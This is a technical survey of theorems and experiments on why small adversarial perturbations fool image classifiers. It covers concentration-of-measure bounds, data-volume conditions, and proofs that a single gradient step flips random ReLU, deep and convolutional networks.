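For an input close to a flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses the boundary is provably exponentially small in the input dimension d. A tester who relies on noise would therefore need exponentially many samples to expect even one error. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the distance to such a boundary would cross it about once in 70 million tries. The measured error rates under noise are much higher than a single flat boundary would produce. One reason may be that the attack did not always find the nearest error.

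Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise did little to protect CIFAR-10 networks and greatly reduced their accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance from images to the decision boundary. Both can be right, since the boundary can move away from images and still be close enough for an attacker to cross.

### Are photographs spread out enough?

Except for the results about noise, these theorems assume that data spread widely through the space, but images have much more structure. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their bound could hold for MNIST, where the digits vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most. They constructed a set of errors covering 1% of the digits, at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, about 70% of a digit's length as a vector.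 An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, or 14% of that length, so the error rate alone does not force errors to be this close on MNIST. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated average distance of 5.0, although attacks may have missed closer errors.

Dimension alone explains little about how easily a classifier can be fooled. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes the difference to the photographs being more complex and more spread out within the space.

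Another objection is that small perturbations that fool networks seldom seem to fool people. If people really are robust classifiers of photographs, then photographs can't satisfy the assumptions of a theorem that rules out such classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues accept this about their own theorem. They write that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input cannot be a correct model of natural images.

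In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derived a condition the data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier is correct everywhere within distance ε of a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−εd), where d is the input dimension.

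An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region where the classifier gives the right answer, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. For example, reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 10% leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume.

Confining the data to a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could lie in the same small set. But Pal and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy sets at least 2ε apart. This classifier assigns to each class all points within ε of its set.

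Such sets may not look small. If each of the d pixels in a dark image has a random value between 0 and 0.5, and each pixel in a bright image has a random value between 0.5 and 1, each class fills only 2⁻ᵈ of the space of possible images. A threshold on average brightness still separates the classes perfectly, and moving a typical dark image to that threshold takes a change with 87% of the image's Euclidean norm.

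Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere, where one class is packed into a small cap and the other is spread evenly over the rest. Concentration of measure helps the classifier here because it places nearly all of the second class near the equator, far from the cap, so a flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. The example doesn't contradict the 2018 theorems, which require less tightly packed classes, and it doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier.

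Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real classes occupy, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its images vary, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λd). For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32×32 images to 2.91 for 96×96 images, so the volume shrank even faster than exponentially as the dimension d grew. The other two datasets followed the same pattern.

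With λ = 0.80, the theorem for the cube gives a guarantee only for perturbations that change a typical pixel by at least about half its full range. Real attacks typically needed changes of 1% or less. The estimates of λ are rough, because the boxes required at least 30,000 images per class, and the researchers made most of these by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals. But λ would have to be more than two thousand times smaller for the theorem to guarantee anything for attacks of that size.

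The theorems therefore do not explain why the networks in this study became easier to fool as resolution rose. An attacker who chose the wrong answer in advance needed a perturbation only about 1.5 to 2 times as long, on average, as one who accepted any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes in high dimensions, but their proof again assumes that no class is too dense anywhere.

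### Why are the errors so easy to find?

Proving that an error exists nearby does not explain why a gradient attack finds it in a few steps. An error could lie within 1% of every photograph and still be too hard for any practical search to find, as *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* acknowledges.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives a partial answer: attacks that run in polynomial time, provided the classifier's error rate is not negligible. Polynomial time means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension, which can still be far more than one gradient step. Sutton and colleagues prove that gradient attacks succeed in a simple model, but its classifier is linear, so the gradient points straight at the boundary. Explaining why a single step succeeds against a neural network requires analyzing the function the network computes.

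## Why does one small step flip a wide network with random weights?

Studying networks with random weights separates the effect of architecture from the effects of data and training. Training also starts from random weights, and Gaussian weights are simple enough to calculate with. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, add that a network's fragility is most interesting when some other classifier of the same data is robust, as people seem to be when classifying photographs. The geometric theorems of 2018 exclude this case, but theorems about random networks cover it because they assume almost nothing about the inputs.

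### From a few coordinates to a short step

This line of work began with attacks that change only a few coordinates. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that if an attacker may change each coordinate by any amount, fooling a ReLU network takes changes to roughly as many coordinates as there are classes.

An attacker wants to change an image x so that the network gives it the same answer as another image y. The network is piecewise linear, so its scores follow a path of straight segments as the input moves in a straight line from x to y. The attacker can reproduce this path by changing only as many coordinates of x as there are classes. On each linear piece, a square matrix turns changes in those coordinates into changes in the scores. A typical square matrix has an inverse, so the attacker can work out, one piece at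 a time, which changes keep the scores on the path. This may take thousands of steps, all in the same few coordinates, and at the end the altered x has exactly the scores of y.

The path can get stuck where a neuron switches on or off, but an extra coordinate usually lets it continue. In a test on an MNIST network with 256 hidden neurons and 95.72% accuracy, changing the same 11 pixels by different amounts could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit. The algorithm never succeeded with 10 pixels.

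This argument applies to trained networks, but it doesn't limit how far a pixel moves. Daniely and Schacham show why this matters with a linear classifier that has 784 inputs between −1 and 1, no weight larger than 1/28, and an output of 1. To flip the sign by changing 11 inputs, the changes must add up to at least 28, so at least one input must move by 2.5 or more and leave its permitted range. The argument also doesn't limit the Euclidean (l2) length of the change, because many small steps can add up to a long one. Shamir and colleagues left the l2 case open.

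Daniely and Schacham studied random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, where each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the width before it. The attacker changes the input by gradient flow, which means following the gradient in infinitely small steps. They showed that for any fixed non-zero input x, the flow flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows.

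Their proof uses the fact that a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c, even after a large share of its columns is deleted. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of such matrices with the columns for inactive neurons deleted, so with t layers its length is at least cᵗ. This bound holds throughout a neighbourhood of x, because few strongly active neurons switch off there. For inputs of length √d, the output has magnitude at most about √(log d), so a gradient flow of length √(log d)/cᵗ is enough to change its sign.

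The proof guarantees that the gradient never becomes short, but its direction may still change, so the attacker has to keep following it. The requirement that layers shrink is a bigger restriction. For CIFAR-10 images, the first hidden layer would have to be much narrower than 3,072 neurons. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not shrink. They also trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, where one unit is 3.6% of the image's length.

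### The two-layer theorem

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the hidden layer can be much wider than the input and that a single gradient step is enough. Their network is the two-layer formula with a general activation function ψ in place of the ReLU:

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₘψ(wₘ·x)]

The input has length √d, and the entries of each wⱼ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so each wⱼ·x is a standard normal variable.

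For a fixed input x and failure probability γ, the theorem shows that a single step along the gradient (or against it, if f(x) is positive) flips the sign of f with probability at least 1 − γ over the weights. The step's length is at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)), whatever d is. The conditions are below, and the constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ differ between the two rows.

| Activation | Lower limit on width | Conditions on dimension |
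|---|---|---|
| Smooth: ψ is not constant, and ψ and its derivative are Lipschitz | m ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) | d ≥ C₂ log(m/γ) log(1/γ) |
| ReLU | m ≥ C₁ log⁶(d) log(1/γ) | d ≥ C₂ log³(d) log(1/γ) and d/log(d) ≥ C₃ log⁴(m) log(1/γ) |

The last column also gives an upper limit on the width m. With a smooth activation, log m must be small compared with d, so m can grow faster than any power of d but not exponentially in d. With the ReLU, m can grow roughly like exp(d^0.24), and according to the paper, a small change to the proof would allow any exponent below 1/2. These formulas describe how the limit grows with d and don't give its value at a particular d. At d = 3,072, exp(d^0.24) is only about 960, while exp(d^0.5) is about 10²⁴.

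### Three estimates

**The output is of order 1.** The random signs aⱼ make the cross terms in f(x)² average to zero, so the mean of f(x)² equals the mean of ψ(Z)² for a standard normal Z. For the ReLU this mean is 1/2, because half the neurons output zero. In a wide network, f(x) is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71.

**The gradient's length is of order 1.** The gradient is

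∇f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + aₘψ′(wₘ·x)wₘ]

For the ReLU, ψ′ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over roughly half the neurons. Whether neuron j is active depends only on the component of wⱼ along x, and the other d − 1 components are independent of it. Given which neurons are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to x is therefore exactly Gaussian, with a length of about √(1/2), or 0.71. Montanari and Wu use the same split and find that the part along x has a length of only about 1/√d.

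**The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.** For a smooth activation, the curvature of f at x in a fixed direction is of order 1/d, because each (wⱼ·u)² is about 1/d for a unit vector u and the random signs largely cancel. Taking the maximum over all directions in d-dimensional space increases this by a factor of about √d, so the greatest curvature is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, which is small compared with the gradient when R is much smaller than √d.

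### From the estimates to a sign flip

Let g = ∇f(x), and consider the step u = ηg/‖g‖², which would change the output by exactly η if f were linear. Suppose that, within distance ‖u‖ of x, the gradient never differs from g by more than a fraction ρ of its length. The lemma is that

|f(x + u) − f(x) − η| ≤ ρ|η|

To prove this, let h(t) = f(x + tu) be the output along the step, for t between 0 and 1. The slope h′(t) is ∇f(x + tu)·u, which differs from g·u = η by (∇f(x + tu) − g)·u. The absolute value of this difference is at most ρ‖g‖‖u‖, which equals ρ|η| because ‖u‖ = |η|/‖g‖. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the result.

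Setting η = −2f(x) would take a linear function from f(x) to −f(x). If ρ is below 1/2, the error is less than |f(x)|, so the output changes sign. The step has length 2|f(x)|/‖g‖, which is of order 1, while the input has length √d.

Goodfellow's explanation is thus correct for random networks. They are nearly linear over the size of the attacker's step, and the linear function they resemble has a random direction.

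### Why the proof limits the width

The attacker's step depends on the weights, so the proof has to show that the gradient is stable under every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R at once, not just under one chosen in advance.

For a fixed δ and a fixed unit vector v, the quantity v·(∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)) is a sum of m independent terms with random signs. It is of order R/d, and much larger values are extremely unlikely. Bubeck and colleagues cover all pairs (v, δ) with a grid of spacing s, which takes up to (10R/s)²ᵈ points. A bound that holds at every grid point at once is larger, about R√(log(R/s)/d).

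The proof must still cover the points between those on the grid. It uses the worst case, in which the contributions of all m neurons add up without cancelling, so a move of length s changes the quantity by up to about sR√m. The grid spacing must be about 1/m to make this change negligible. The final bound is therefore about R√(log(Rm)/d), plus a term that shrinks as the width grows, and it is small only when log m is much smaller than d.

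Width therefore affects the upper limit only through the fineness of the grid. The limit is not evidence that exponentially wide networks are robust, and Montanari and Wu later removed it by studying f only along the gradient.

### Why the ReLU needs its own argument

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, which can happen between two points however close they are. The proof therefore can't assume that what it shows about the gradient at a grid point also holds at nearby points. Instead, it counts the neurons that switch between them.

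Few neurons switch over a distance R. The input to neuron j, wⱼ·x, is of order 1, and the perturbation changes it by about R/√d. Each neuron switches with probability at most about R√(2 log(d)/d). The proof uses a grid with spacing finer than 1/m⁴ and shows that at most 4d neurons can switch anywhere in the neighbourhood of each grid point. The terms of any 4d neurons sum to a vector of length at most √(d/m), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so the jumps these switches cause are negligible if m is sufficiently larger than d.

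The first version of Bubeck and colleagues' paper had only this argument, which left out widths close to d. The final version adds a second argument for widths up to d log³ d, refining the method of Daniely and Schacham. At most 2m/log³ d neurons have inputs within 1/log³ d of zero. Any other neuron switches only if its input changes by at least that much, and the weight matrix can't stretch a short perturbation enough to switch many of these neurons at once. The gradient then changes by at most 60/log d.

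That bound goes to zero as d grows, but so slowly that it falls below the gradient's typical length of 0.71 only when d is about 10³⁷. The theorem for narrower ReLU networks holds in the limit of large d, so for images of realistic size we have to rely on approximate calculations and experiments.

### An example with 3,072 inputs

One example is a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons and an input with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The input's length is √3,072, or 55.4. The output has a standard deviation of 0.71 and the gradient has a length of about 0.71, so the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, has roughly the same distribution as the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

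| Step length | Relative to input | Chance of flipping the sign | Neurons that switch | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 38% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 68% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 95% | 1.1% | 15% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 99.7% | 1.7% | 19% |

The share of neurons that switch is the angle between the old input and the new one, divided by 180°. The last column gives the length of the resulting change in the gradient as a share of the gradient's length. At a step length of 2, about 1,100 of the 100,000 neurons switch and the gradient changes by 15%, far below the 50% that the lemma allows. Most of this change is perpendicular to the step, so it barely affects the output.

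An attacker can't flip the output with a step much smaller than ‖x‖/√d. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) calls this distance essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear function has its boundary that far from x. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for infinitely wide random networks.

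### One direction for many inputs

For the ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the sum of all the vectors aⱼwⱼ would work in place of the gradient step. This direction does not depend on x. To see why it works, write max(0, t) as half of t plus half of |t|. With S = (1/√m)(a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ), the network becomes

f(x) = ½ S·x + ½ · (1/√m) · [a₁|w₁·x| + … + aₘ|wₘ·x|]

The first half is linear, with the same gradient ½S at every input. The gradient of the second half varies with x and is nearly perpendicular to S. Since S has a length of about 1, moving along it changes the output by about 1/2 per unit of distance, compared with 0.71 along the full gradient, so the step must be about 1.4 times as long to produce the same change. In the example above, a step of 5% of the input's length along S or −S, whichever moves the output toward zero, flips the output's sign about 95% of the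 time.

But a single vector can't flip both labels. Subtracting a multiple of S lowers nearly every output, which flips inputs the network labels +1 but makes those it labels −1 harder to flip. For those, an attacker has to add a multiple of S instead.

This shared direction also explains why, as *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves, a linear classifier can separate the one-step perturbations of many inputs when each is labeled with the class of its input. In the ReLU network here, S defines such a classifier, because the perturbations that lower the output point away from S and those that raise it point towards S.

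Random weights thus offer a simple reason why one perturbation can work on many images, but they do not explain why perturbations transfer between networks. S depends on the weights, and two networks with independent weights have nearly perpendicular versions of it. De Palma and colleagues prove that an input can probably move some constant fraction of its length in a direction chosen without looking at the weights before it meets a boundary. An attack built on one random network is such a direction for another. Transfer must therefore come from something that trained networks share, such as their data or their training method.

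### The experiments

Bubeck and colleagues tested ReLU networks with input dimensions from 10 to 500 and widths from 10 to a million. For each combination, they drew 100 networks and 100 random inputs per network, and searched for the smallest multiple of the gradient that flips the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer, the search always succeeded when the input dimension and width were both above 50. The same was true of networks with up to six hidden layers, but only at larger input dimensions and widths.

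The success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. Such a step has a length of about 14, twice that of an input with 50 dimensions. The stronger evidence is that the average multiple needed and the gradient's length both stayed approximately constant as d and m grew. The input's length grows like √d, so the relative perturbation falls like 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. Using random inputs instead of photographs makes no difference, because Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so only the input's length matters.

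### Labels, classes and training

The theorem shows that a small step changes the network's answer, not that the new answer is wrong. A random network's answers are unrelated to the true classes, so on balanced data half of the flips would correct a wrong answer. The theorem also requires the input to be fixed before the weights are drawn. As Daniely and Schacham point out, this covers most inputs from any distribution chosen in advance, but training makes the weights depend on the data.

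The network also has a single output, so the theorem covers only two classes. For random weights, it should extend easily to more. Bubeck and colleagues say that their proof also works for Gaussian output weights, and the difference between two class scores computed with such weights is again a random two-layer network. A step that raises any rival's score above the leading class's changes the network's answer, though not necessarily to one the attacker has chosen.

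The serious gap in this explanation is that it doesn't cover trained weights, since the cancellations in all three estimates depend on independent random signs. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri state the near-linearity argument without reference to randomness. An adversarial example exists near x whenever |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is much smaller than ‖x‖ and the gradient changes little over that distance. They leave open whether trained networks satisfy this condition. The comparison of one-step and 20-step attacks by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggests that one step is often not enough after ordinary training.

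Training seems to change the size of the smallest perturbation less than it changes near-linearity. De Palma and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in random and trained networks. On MNIST the two distances were very close, and on CIFAR-10 training reduced the distance by a factor of about three.

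## Does the result hold for unlimited width, more layers and convolutional networks?

Bubeck and colleagues proved that one gradient step flips a two-layer network with random weights, but only if the width m grows more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d. They left exponential width open. The case matters because much of the theory of wide networks lets m go to infinity while d stays fixed. The output is a sum of m independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. For the two-layer ReLU network, the cosine between the hidden layer's responses to two inputs at an angle θ, which is also the correlation between the two outputs, tends to

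ρ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Montanari and Wu found the limit on width puzzling because it could suggest that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones that generalise about equally well. They proved that exponentially wide networks have no such advantage, and their result also covers the Gaussian process.

### Linearity in one direction

The earlier proof limited the width because it had to control the gradient throughout a d-dimensional ball around x. Montanari and Wu look only at the point where the attacker's step ends. This is difficult because the direction of the step depends on the same random weights as the function.

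They deal with this by keeping track of how much the step reveals about the weights. Write gⱼ = wⱼ·x for the input to neuron j, and let the output weights aⱼ be standard normal. As in the two-layer proof, the slopes ψ′(gⱼ) leave the part of wⱼ perpendicular to x independent and Gaussian, so a fresh draw can replace it without changing any probability. The gradient therefore splits exactly into

∇f(x) = αx + βz

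where z is a standard Gaussian vector with its component along x removed, independent of α and β, and

α = (1/(d√m)) · Σⱼ aⱼgⱼψ′(gⱼ)

β² = (1/(dm)) · Σⱼ aⱼ²ψ′(gⱼ)²

For the ReLU, α is simply f(x)/d, so for inputs of length √d the part along x is negligible.

The attacker now moves by s∇f(x), against the sign of f(x). This step reveals one more combination of the weight vectors, and resampling whatever it leaves undetermined gives the new input to neuron j:

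gⱼ′ = (1 − μ)gⱼ − νaⱼψ′(gⱼ) − κuⱼ

Each uⱼ is an independent standard normal variable. The number μ is of order s/d, ν has the same sign as f(x) and a size of about s/√m, and κ is of order s/√d. In a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 100,000 neurons, a step of length 2 moves each neuron's input by a random amount of about 0.036 and a systematic amount of about 0.009. The random movements mostly cancel in the output, while the systematic ones add up.

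Because μ, ν and κ depend on the weights, the proof must control the error for all small values of these three numbers at once. These values form a three-dimensional region however many neurons there are, so the region is easy to cover and the proof no longer needs a limit on width. The output changes by s times the mean of ψ′(Z)², where Z is standard normal, plus an error that vanishes as m and d grow.

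The theorem requires ψ to be continuous and not constant. Its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere, and grow no faster than a polynomial. As m and d both go to infinity, at any relative rates, the probability that one step flips the sign approaches 1 and the step's relative length approaches 0. The step's length must grow with d, though arbitrarily slowly, for the failure rate to approach zero. For the ReLU, for example, a step of fixed length 2 succeeds about 95% of the time in the limit.

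This theorem doesn't give the rate at which the success probability approaches 1, but a second theorem does for activations with a bounded slope, such as the ReLU. Its bound on the failure probability includes an unspecified constant times (d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)). Before multiplying by that constant, d^(−1/4) is 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.05 for a large photograph, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for images of realistic size.

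The scale of the input also matters for some activations. Montanari and Wu give the example ψ(t) = max(0, t − 1) with inputs much shorter than √d. At a length of 0.1√d, a neuron's input has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it would have to be ten standard deviations above its mean to exceed the threshold of 1. Every neuron is off, so the output is exactly zero and a small perturbation doesn't change it. Scale doesn't matter for the ReLU, because doubling the input of a network without bias terms just doubles its output.

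### More layers

In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number L of hidden layers. With probability at least 1 − γ, a gradient step flips the sign of the output at a relative length of at most

Cᴸ · √(log(1/γ)/d)

for some constant C. The narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. For large networks, it is enough that each width is at most a polynomial in every other, so the layers no longer have to shrink as they did in Daniely and Schacham's theorem.

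The factor Cᴸ probably overstates how robust deep networks are. It arises because the proof bounds |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ separately and loses a constant factor at each layer. Without bias terms, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x, and a lemma in the paper implies that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction at any depth. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, therefore has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear function.

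The harder task is to show that the gradient stays nearly constant. Bartlett and colleagues write its change between two inputs as a sum of L terms, one per layer, each accounting for the neurons that switch on or off in that layer. They bound each term with a grid of test points, as in the two-layer proof, but start a new grid wherever a layer is narrower than all those before it. If a ball in 3,072 dimensions passes through a layer of 100 neurons, its image has at most 100 dimensions, so the grid for later layers only has to cover those 100.

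The theorem is about the limit of very large networks. For one hidden layer, the proof raises a logarithm to the power 240, so its condition would require dimensions above 10⁷⁸⁰ even if the other constants were 1. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues with up to six hidden layers support the result at ordinary sizes.

Montanari and Wu also removed the upper limit on width for multi-layer networks. Their theorem requires the number of layers to be fixed and every width to grow with d, but each width can grow at any rate. The activation can differ from layer to layer.

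The result requires some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth L is at least d³ and all layers have the same, suitably large width, then with probability at least 0.9 the output of the random ReLU network varies by at most a fraction of about √(log(d)/d) over the whole sphere of inputs. The network therefore gives every input the same label, and no perturbation can change it.

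This happens because each layer of a very wide network turns an angle θ between two inputs into a new angle whose cosine is ρ(θ). Perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 53° after three, 29° after ten and about 5° after a hundred. In a deep enough network, the last layer receives nearly the same direction whatever the input was. Small angles shrink much more slowly. Two inputs 1° apart, which is about the size of a successful attack when d = 3,072, are still about 0.84° apart after a hundred layers. A deep random network therefore pushes its outputs towards a single value but doesn't reduce their small-scale variation to the same extent.

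For 3,072 inputs, d³ is 29 billion layers, so the theorem doesn't describe any real network. How sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and d³ is an open question. Montanari and Wu point out that the very deep network resists attack only because it doesn't give each label to a substantial share of the sphere. If a network did, isoperimetry would again put most inputs close to a change of label. But they expect those changes to be harder to find with a single gradient step as depth makes the function rougher.

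### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Suppose an input has q positions with c numbers, or channels, at each (three for a colour photograph), so that d = cq. Because its weights are shared, a convolutional layer has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected one, so the earlier proofs don't carry over directly.

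*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies the geometry used in the 2018 theorems to the random weights instead of random data, and does not analyse the gradient.

Suppose we rotate the list of c channel values at every position of a fixed input x by the same random rotation. If the first layer has standard random weights, this has the same effect as drawing new weights. The output of a random network at x therefore has the same distribution as the output of a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of x. If the fixed network labels a substantial share of the copies +1 and a substantial share −1, isoperimetry for the group of rotations implies that nearly every copy is close to one with the opposite label. So x is probably close to an input that the random network labels differently.

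The proof must still show that both labels are common. This follows immediately if the activation is odd, meaning ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), as with tanh. The whole network is then odd, and if c is even, reversing the sign of every channel is a rotation, so exactly half the copies with a non-zero output have a positive one. The proof uses no other property of the later layers, so the theorem allows any width and any depth. Very deep ReLU networks can be immune to attack by giving every input the same label, which an odd network can't do because it always gives x and −x opposite labels.

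The theorem guarantees a sign change, or an output of exactly zero at x, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), within a relative distance of

(τ/√(c − 2)) · ‖x‖ₛₚ/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ₛₚ is the largest factor by which x, written as a c × q matrix, stretches any vector. The ratio ‖x‖ₛₚ/‖x‖ is 1 when the lists of channel values at all positions are multiples of one another, and can fall to about 1/√min(c, q) when the lists are unrelated.

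For a success probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9. In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs (q = 1), the guaranteed distance is then about 20% of the input's length, compared with 3.5% for a random linear function. For a first layer that slides over the pixels of a colour photograph, c is only 3 and the formula is useless. The formula is more useful if the first layer cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 positions with 768 channels each. The distance is then about 4% if the patches are unrelated and 39% if they are all multiples of one patch. Neighbouring patches of real photographs tend to look alike, which weakens the guarantee.

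Daniely also covers convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth. The proof for these networks requires showing that each label appears on at least a fraction 1/log c of the rotated copies, which increases the distance by a factor of about log c. Neither theorem provides a way to find the perturbation.

In 2026, Daniely and Mehalel recovered both the single gradient step and the full 1/√d. For a fixed input whose entries are all at most 1 in absolute value, a gradient step whose length does not grow with d flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are not close to zero, the input's length is of order √d, so the relative length of the step is of order 1/√d. With 4,096 positions and 64 channels, 1/√d is 0.2%, compared with 12.5% for 1/√c.

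They pay for this with stronger assumptions:

- The depth is constant, and the number of channels grows by at most a fixed factor from layer to layer.
- Every layer has at most q channels and at least a constant times log q.
- The activation is zero at zero and twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives, and its slopes at t and −t are never both close to zero.

The last condition allows smooth versions of the ReLU but excludes the ReLU itself and tanh, which is flat at both ends. The second condition may not hold for colour photographs, which have only three channels, while log q is already about 7 for a 32 × 32 image. Whether three channels are enough depends on the constant.

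As in the two-layer proof, the gradient must stay nearly constant over the length of the step. To show that it does, Daniely and Mehalel need to know how much a convolutional layer can stretch a perturbation, which depends on the singular values of the layer's matrix. Standard results about random matrices assume independent entries, but the entries of a convolutional layer's matrix are not independent. For example, a layer with 32 × 32 positions, 64 channels in and out, and 3 × 3 windows has a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. That matrix has more than four billion entries but only 36,864 independent weights.

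Fourier analysis splits the huge matrix into separate blocks, because a convolution turns a pattern of one spatial frequency into a pattern of the same frequency. Each block acts on a space of at most 2c dimensions, or 128 here, where the standard methods work. Each block's singular values lie between two positive constants except with probability at most 0.01/q. There are at most q blocks, so the bounds hold for all of them with probability at least 0.99. The number of channels must be at least of order log q to make each block's failure probability small enough.

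### The theorems compared

In this table, "small" perturbations are relative to the length of the input, and constants are left out.

| Work | Architecture and width | Hidden layers | Activation | Relative perturbation | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, each layer much narrower than the last | Fixed number | ReLU | 1/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
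| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, width below exponential in d (about exp(d^0.24) for ReLU) | One | ReLU or smooth | 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, no exponential gap between widths | Fixed number L | ReLU | Cᴸ/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, any growing widths | Fixed number | Nearly any | Slightly more than 1/√d | One gradient step |
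| Daniely, odd networks | Convolutional first layer, then any widths | Any number | Odd | 1/√c or less | Existence only |
| Daniely, ReLU networks | Convolutional, more than order log d channels | Fixed number | ReLU | (log c)/√c or less | Existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, limited growth in channels | Fixed number | Smooth, not ReLU | 1/√d | One gradient step |

### Why can't the perturbation be much smaller?

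Even a random linear function has its boundary about ‖x‖/√d from x. De Palma and colleagues show that infinitely wide random networks have no boundaries closer than about this distance, although a nonlinear network could in principle have closer ones that can't be found from the gradient at x. Their result includes networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

In this limit the network is a Gaussian process, so f(x) is a normal variable. The decision boundary can lie within a distance r of x only if f changes by at least |f(x)| somewhere within that distance. De Palma and colleagues use the covariances to show that the largest change is at most of order r√d/‖x‖ standard deviations of f(x), up to logarithmic factors. For small γ, the probability that f(x) is within γ standard deviations of zero is about 0.8γ. So, except with a probability of order γ, the boundary is farther than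 about γ‖x‖/√d from x, again up to logarithmic factors.

The formula's constants are loose. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, it guarantees a relative distance of only 0.007% with probability one half, while the median distance in a wide two-layer ReLU network is about 1.2%. The guarantee is also weaker for networks that shrink the image before their final layers. For example, shrinking it from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 positions divides the guaranteed distance by four.

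Experiments support the scaling much better than the constants. De Palma and colleagues attacked 200 random residual networks at ten random images each, for a range of image sizes. From about 100 dimensions upwards, the median relative distance fell like 1/√d in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The share of random images with an adversarial example within a given distance also grew in proportion to that distance over most of the range, as the argument about f(x) predicts.

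Bounds on the Lipschitz constant give a similar guarantee at finite width, since no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/Lip(f) can flip the sign. For a single hidden layer, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) found the right order, but its upper bound for deeper networks grew exponentially with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for networks without bias terms whose width is at least of order dL⁶ log(eL), where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the weights are scaled so that f(x) is of order 1 for inputs of length √d, then Lip(f) is of order

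√(log(eL))

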